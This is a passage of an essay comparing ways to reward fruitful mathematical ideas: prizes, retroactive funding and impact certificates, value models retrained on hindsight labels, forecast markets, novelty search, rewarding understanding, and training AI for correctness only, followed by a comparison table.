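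The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40, so its jury has to rely on near-term signals such as the solution of a famous problem. According to the Fields Institute's *The Fields Medal*, the International Mathematical Union added the age limit after the founder, John Charles Fields, had proposed a medal to encourage further effort as well as recognise distinguished research. The Abel Prize has no age limit, so its jury can consider the work that followed a proof. It is worth 7.5 million Norwegian kroner (about €670,000), as the German science news service idw reported. The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters' *Gerd Faltings awarded the 2026 Abel Prize* (2026) lists Faltings's "powerful tools" in the citation before the conjectures he proved, and credits him with frameworks that guided decades of later work.

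The researcher bears nearly all the risk, and a late prize is a weak incentive. At an interest rate of 5%, 7.5 million kroner due in 43 years is worth about 920,000 today, before allowing for the small chance of winning. The Abel Prize can't have motivated the 1983 proof, because Norway first awarded it in 2003. Heegner died before mathematicians accepted his work. Prizes may still influence many people who will never win one, by showing younger researchers what the community values.

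### Retroactive funding and impact certificates

Retroactive funding pays for many smaller projects after they have proved useful. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) traces the reasoning to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argued in 2021 that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Optimism, a related network, ran the largest experiment, reserving 859 million of its tokens, a fifth of the total supply, for such payments.

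The promise seems to have had little effect at first. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* reports that many recipients in one round were surprised to be paid, which suggests they did not count on the money when they did the work. The promise weakened in January 2026, when Optimism's *Season 9* announced that the programme would stop for at least twelve months and that the foundation in charge might propose another use for the reserved tokens. By August, Optimism had committed only 9.5% of them and forecast no payments for the year to April 2027, according to its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026).

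A mathematician whose work may take thirty years to show its value needs a long-term funding commitment. An endowment could provide one, because universities generally cannot repurpose money donated for academic mathematics, as Etingof and Gerovitch note.

Researchers also need an income while they wait. Impact certificates, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Certificates of impact*, can help provide it. EA Forum's *Certificates of Impact* explains that a certificate's holder can claim credit for a project's impact and sell that claim. In an impact market, investors fund projects early in return for certificates and hope that a charitable funder will later buy the certificates of successful projects at a higher price. This moves much of the risk from the researcher to the investor.

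The blogger Scott Alexander describes a small trial in *Impact market mini grants results*. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects related to forecasting, and after six months five judges valued the results. One investor, who had bought all of a teaching project for $300, received $7,500. The other 17 projects lost money, although the organisers later raised their offers for two of them enough for their investors to profit.

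One project was still unfinished when the judges met. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander regretted that the judges had ended up forecasting, which the market was supposed to make unnecessary. Research whose value takes decades to show would raise the same problem at every early settlement date. In *What happened to impact markets*, a founder of the funding platform Manifund concludes that small trials like this one weren't worth the overhead, but still considers impact markets the best way yet known to coordinate large-scale charity.

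Readers of Christiano's proposal disagreed about resale. One argued that buyers would try to guess what other buyers will pay, so prices would stop reflecting the good a project had done. This reader preferred a rule that lets anyone take over a certificate by paying more than its last price. The previous owner would get a refund, and the project's creator would get the increase. Another replied that this rule would remove the reward for investors who find neglected work, and that the price could never fall, even if the work proved worthless. A long delay strengthens the case against resale, because for decades investors could profit only by selling to one another.

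### Retraining on hindsight labels

A promise of payment in 2060 can change what a person does in 2026, because people can anticipate it. A university can plan around such a payment even if its current staff won't live to see it. A model trained in 2026 cannot learn from a reward that arrives in 2060, though a developer could mention a future prize in its instructions, and that might affect its behaviour.

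Later models can still learn from the outcome if somebody keeps the records and periodically retrains the value model. A schedule might look like this:

1. When a system proposes a definition, the developer stores it with everything the system knew at the time. The current value model gives it a provisional score, which serves as the training reward.
2. Every five years, judges assess a random sample of the stored definitions, including ones that nobody used.
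3. Each definition in the sample gets a new label, equal to what it has made possible so far plus the current model's forecast of the rest.
4. The developer trains the next value model to predict the new labels from the original records, and uses it to score new definitions.

For a definition from 2026 that succeeds slowly, the labels might change as follows:

| Year | Realised so far | Forecast of the rest | Label |
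|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2031 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 2046 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 2066 | 80 | 2 | 82 |

This is temporal-difference learning over decades. Each model learns from a forecast made with more evidence than the previous one, and by 2066 nearly all of the label is based on what happened.

The provisional scores may be wrong for many years, and the developer bears that risk. The main objection is that the labels available in 2031 would depend mostly on forecasts, and the part based on observed results would favour ideas whose value shows early. Starting with a value model trained on complete histories from past centuries would reduce this bias, because those histories include ideas that succeeded late. The archive would also have to outlast the company that started it, so a university or library might be a better place to keep it.

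### Paying on a forecast

A funder can also pay researchers immediately based on a forecast, and let the forecasters wait for the outcome. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a market where people bet on how future historians will judge papers. Every paper would have a small chance of being selected for review in, say, 30 years. Independent groups of historians would then rank the selected papers against others of the same period, and the median ranking would be the final verdict. They would consider how much influence a paper had and how much it could have had with more attention, which citation counts cannot show.

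Traders would buy and sell assets that pay out according to how historians rank papers 30 years from now, and today's price would estimate a paper's worth. A trader who bought at 40 could sell at 55 once a new application appeared, without waiting for the ranking. Another generation would re-evaluate some of the historians' verdicts 30 years later, and the historians' own money and status would depend on the result.

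Forecasts can also settle much sooner. Metaculus' *Take the Research Impact Challenge* (2016) invited people to predict whether recent papers would pass a given number of citations by a given date. Questions like these quickly show who is good at forecasting, but only for citations. A market could combine early and late settlement by paying part of the money at five and ten years, based on how people had used an idea by then, and the rest after the historians' review.

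The traders carry the risk, but they may not know enough. A price can combine what many people know, but nobody in 1945 knew that programmers would use categories. Forecasters may also read too much into early results. One project in Alexander's trial was a study by David Rhys-Bernard, who collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the effects of seven randomised experiments. The forecasters strongly overestimated how closely long-run outcomes follow short-run ones. Traders with the same habit would overprice ideas that do well early.

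A market does, however, give anyone who notices such a bias a reason to bet against it. Traders don't have to foresee programming languages for the price to be useful. The price only has to reflect expected fruitfulness, including the small chance of a large success. But it would still be a prediction, so training a model to raise it would favor ideas that traders overrate.

Hanson suggests starting by hiring historians to rank randomly chosen work from 30 to 300 years ago. This seems worth doing even for people who dislike markets, because the rankings would cover forgotten work as well as famous work, and a value model needs hindsight labels for both.

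### Rewarding variety

Another approach gives up on estimating value and rewards ideas for being unlike earlier ones. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving programs that steered simulated robots through a maze. Selecting the robots that ended up nearest the exit worked in only 3 of 40 runs on a hard maze, because the robots got stuck in dead ends close to it. Novelty search ignored the exit and selected robots that finished in unusual places. It worked in 39 of 40. The novelty of a robot x was its average distance from the k most similar results, x₁ to xₖ:

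novelty(x) = [d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + ⋯ + d(x, xₖ)] / k

where d is the distance between two finishing points.

Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to human invention in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). The steps that lead to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, so rewarding visible progress towards the goal steers people away from those steps. Category theory is a good example, since nobody in 1945 who wanted better programming languages would have started with the homology of spaces. In a milder example, Faltings did not set out to prove Mordell's conjecture but hoped that something interesting would come out of his work, according to the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters.

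Variety has a further advantage when a few rare successes account for most of the value. Suppose an idea costs 1 to develop and has a 1% chance of opening up a field worth 500. A developer could spend a budget of 100 on close variants of one idea, but these would probably succeed or fail together. Since opening the same field repeatedly adds nothing, the expected payoff is 5. Spending the budget on a hundred unrelated ideas raises the expected payoff to 500, with a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

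Alexander's trial had a similar pattern. Anyone able to put $300 into each of the 18 projects would have spent $5,400 and received $7,500 from the teaching project alone. The actual investors put their largest sum, $8,000, into a project that the judges saw little need for.

However, the portfolio works only if its ideas have a reasonable chance of success, and novelty doesn't ensure that. If only one new definition in 10,000 would open up a field, a hundred of them have a 1% chance of a success and an expected payoff of 5 for a cost of 100. Screening them first with a filter as good as the one with an AUROC of 0.83 would raise the chance to about 5%, but the portfolio would still lose money. Lehman and Stanley had the same problem when they removed part of the maze's outer wall. The robots could then earn novelty by wandering off into empty space, and the search rarely found the exit. Mathematics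 is also unbounded, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* warns that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that all turn out to be dead ends.

The usual remedy is quality-diversity search, which sorts ideas into kinds and keeps only the best of each. An error of judgement then affects only one kind. But somebody still has to compare ideas of the same kind, and Gangloff's features worked badly for choosing between close variants of a theorem. Trial use may work better. Whoever funds the ideas bears the risk and has to accept that most will fail.

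### Rewarding understanding now

A community can also reward a quality that people can judge soon after the work appears. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that giving credit mainly for theorems holds the subject back.

Thurston drew his evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and published them in a style that few people could follow. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", though he believed plenty of good questions remained. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes in which he tried to convey how he thought, and sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200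 people. He was slow to publish proofs, which left other people room to earn credit, and that field thrived.

Two episodes in one career suggest that good explanation makes an idea more fruitful, though they weren't a controlled experiment. This gives good explanation an advantage over signals such as early citations, which may accompany later value without contributing to it.

Etingof and Gerovitch want to change how universities judge mathematicians. They think AI will end the "ownership culture", in which being first to prove a theorem leads to jobs and prizes. Hiring committees would look instead for broad and deep knowledge, sound judgement and clear communication, and would rely on talks, interviews and long conversations. A theorem proved with a lot of AI help would count as much as one proved without it, and a doctoral thesis would not need to contain the first proof of anything.

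Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit a paper only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem or creating a concept. Work the tools could reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. The two proposals treat an AI-assisted theorem very differently, but both shift credit from proofs to judgement. A drawback of Guo's rule is that the credit for a given kind of work shrinks whenever the tools improve.

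A well-written proof used to be nearly perfect evidence that its author understood it. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) argues that AI has destroyed that connection, so conversation now matters more. Tao suggests publishing a result only if its authors can show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

None of these tests would work on an AI system, because it can speak fluently about almost anything. A developer could instead give mathematicians the system's explanation, later test whether they can use the idea on an unfamiliar problem, and reward the system based on how well they do. Asking them to rate the explanation's clarity would be easier but less reliable. Tao warns that very polished writing can hide the difficult steps, which makes a proof hard to learn from even when it is easy to read.

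The main objection is that people most readily understand ideas close to what they already know, so people with unfamiliar ideas bear the risk. Thurston recalls that topologists took a while to understand his main conjecture about three-dimensional spaces and see why it was relevant. He won them over with years of notes and lectures, so good explanation can lead to approval. But it helped that he was already famous, which Lobachevsky was not.

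### Training for correctness only

The most cautious option is to train AI systems only to produce correct proofs and let people decide what is worth proving and keeping. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, insists that people must remain responsible for judging a result's value. The Fields medallist Yu Deng told Understanding AI that he expects mathematicians to supply the new theories and frameworks while AI handles some of the technical details. The system would then have no flawed measure of value to exploit. Many people with different tastes would also share the choices, so a single mistake would do less damage.

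It takes a lot of human attention. If an expert needs two days to judge the significance of one result, the 706 that OpenAI released in October would take one expert about six working years. *Hostages* (2026) reports that some journals have temporarily stopped accepting submissions because of a surge driven largely by AI. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warned in March of large numbers of papers that are correct and new but give neither authors nor readers any intuition. Rapid solutions might also lead mathematicians to abandon whole fields, as Thurston's theorems did.

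Software can reduce the reviewing load by screening papers. Tao would accept automatic filters that reject papers with poor verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, but he would keep human referees. Weak predictors of value are also more useful for screening than for training, because an editor can still reject a bad paper that the filter passes, although the editor can't recover a good one that it rejects.

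*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) objects to the whole division of labour. It argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it out, which also builds the mental structures they need for later ideas. If so, people who only sorted machine-made proofs would gradually lose the judgement that sorting requires. Etingof and Gerovitch offer a partial answer in their plan for small research groups. Students and a faculty member would discuss a problem, ask an AI system to respond to their notes, and then study, check and develop the response together. This would keep people doing mathematics, but only as fast as they can read, so most machine-made results would still go unexamined.

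A developer could reward only correctness, leaving selection to people, until some measure of value has passed a fair historical test, and would lose little if that happens soon. A permanent rule that only people may select would hold mathematics back if machines become better at choosing, as Tsimerman's doubts about theory-building suggest they might.

### The options side by side

The options differ most in when the reward arrives and who loses if an idea fails:

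| Option | What earns the reward | When | Who bears the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late prizes | Value that has already shown | Years to decades later | Researcher | Weak incentive, and too late to train a model |
| Retroactive funding and impact certificates | Value as judged at a set date | Months to decades later | Researcher or investor | The funder may withdraw, and unfinished work needs a forecast |
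| Retraining on hindsight labels | A provisional score, corrected for later models | At once, with corrections every few years | Developer | Early labels favour quick successes |
| Forecasting markets | The current price | At once | Traders | Nobody may know what the idea is good for |
| Variety | Difference from earlier ideas | At once | Funder of the portfolio | Most new mathematics is worthless |
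| Understanding | Explanations that people can use | Weeks to a few years | Authors of unfamiliar ideas | Favours what people already know |
| Correctness only | Valid proofs | Seconds to hours | Readers, who must do the sorting | Too much for people to read |
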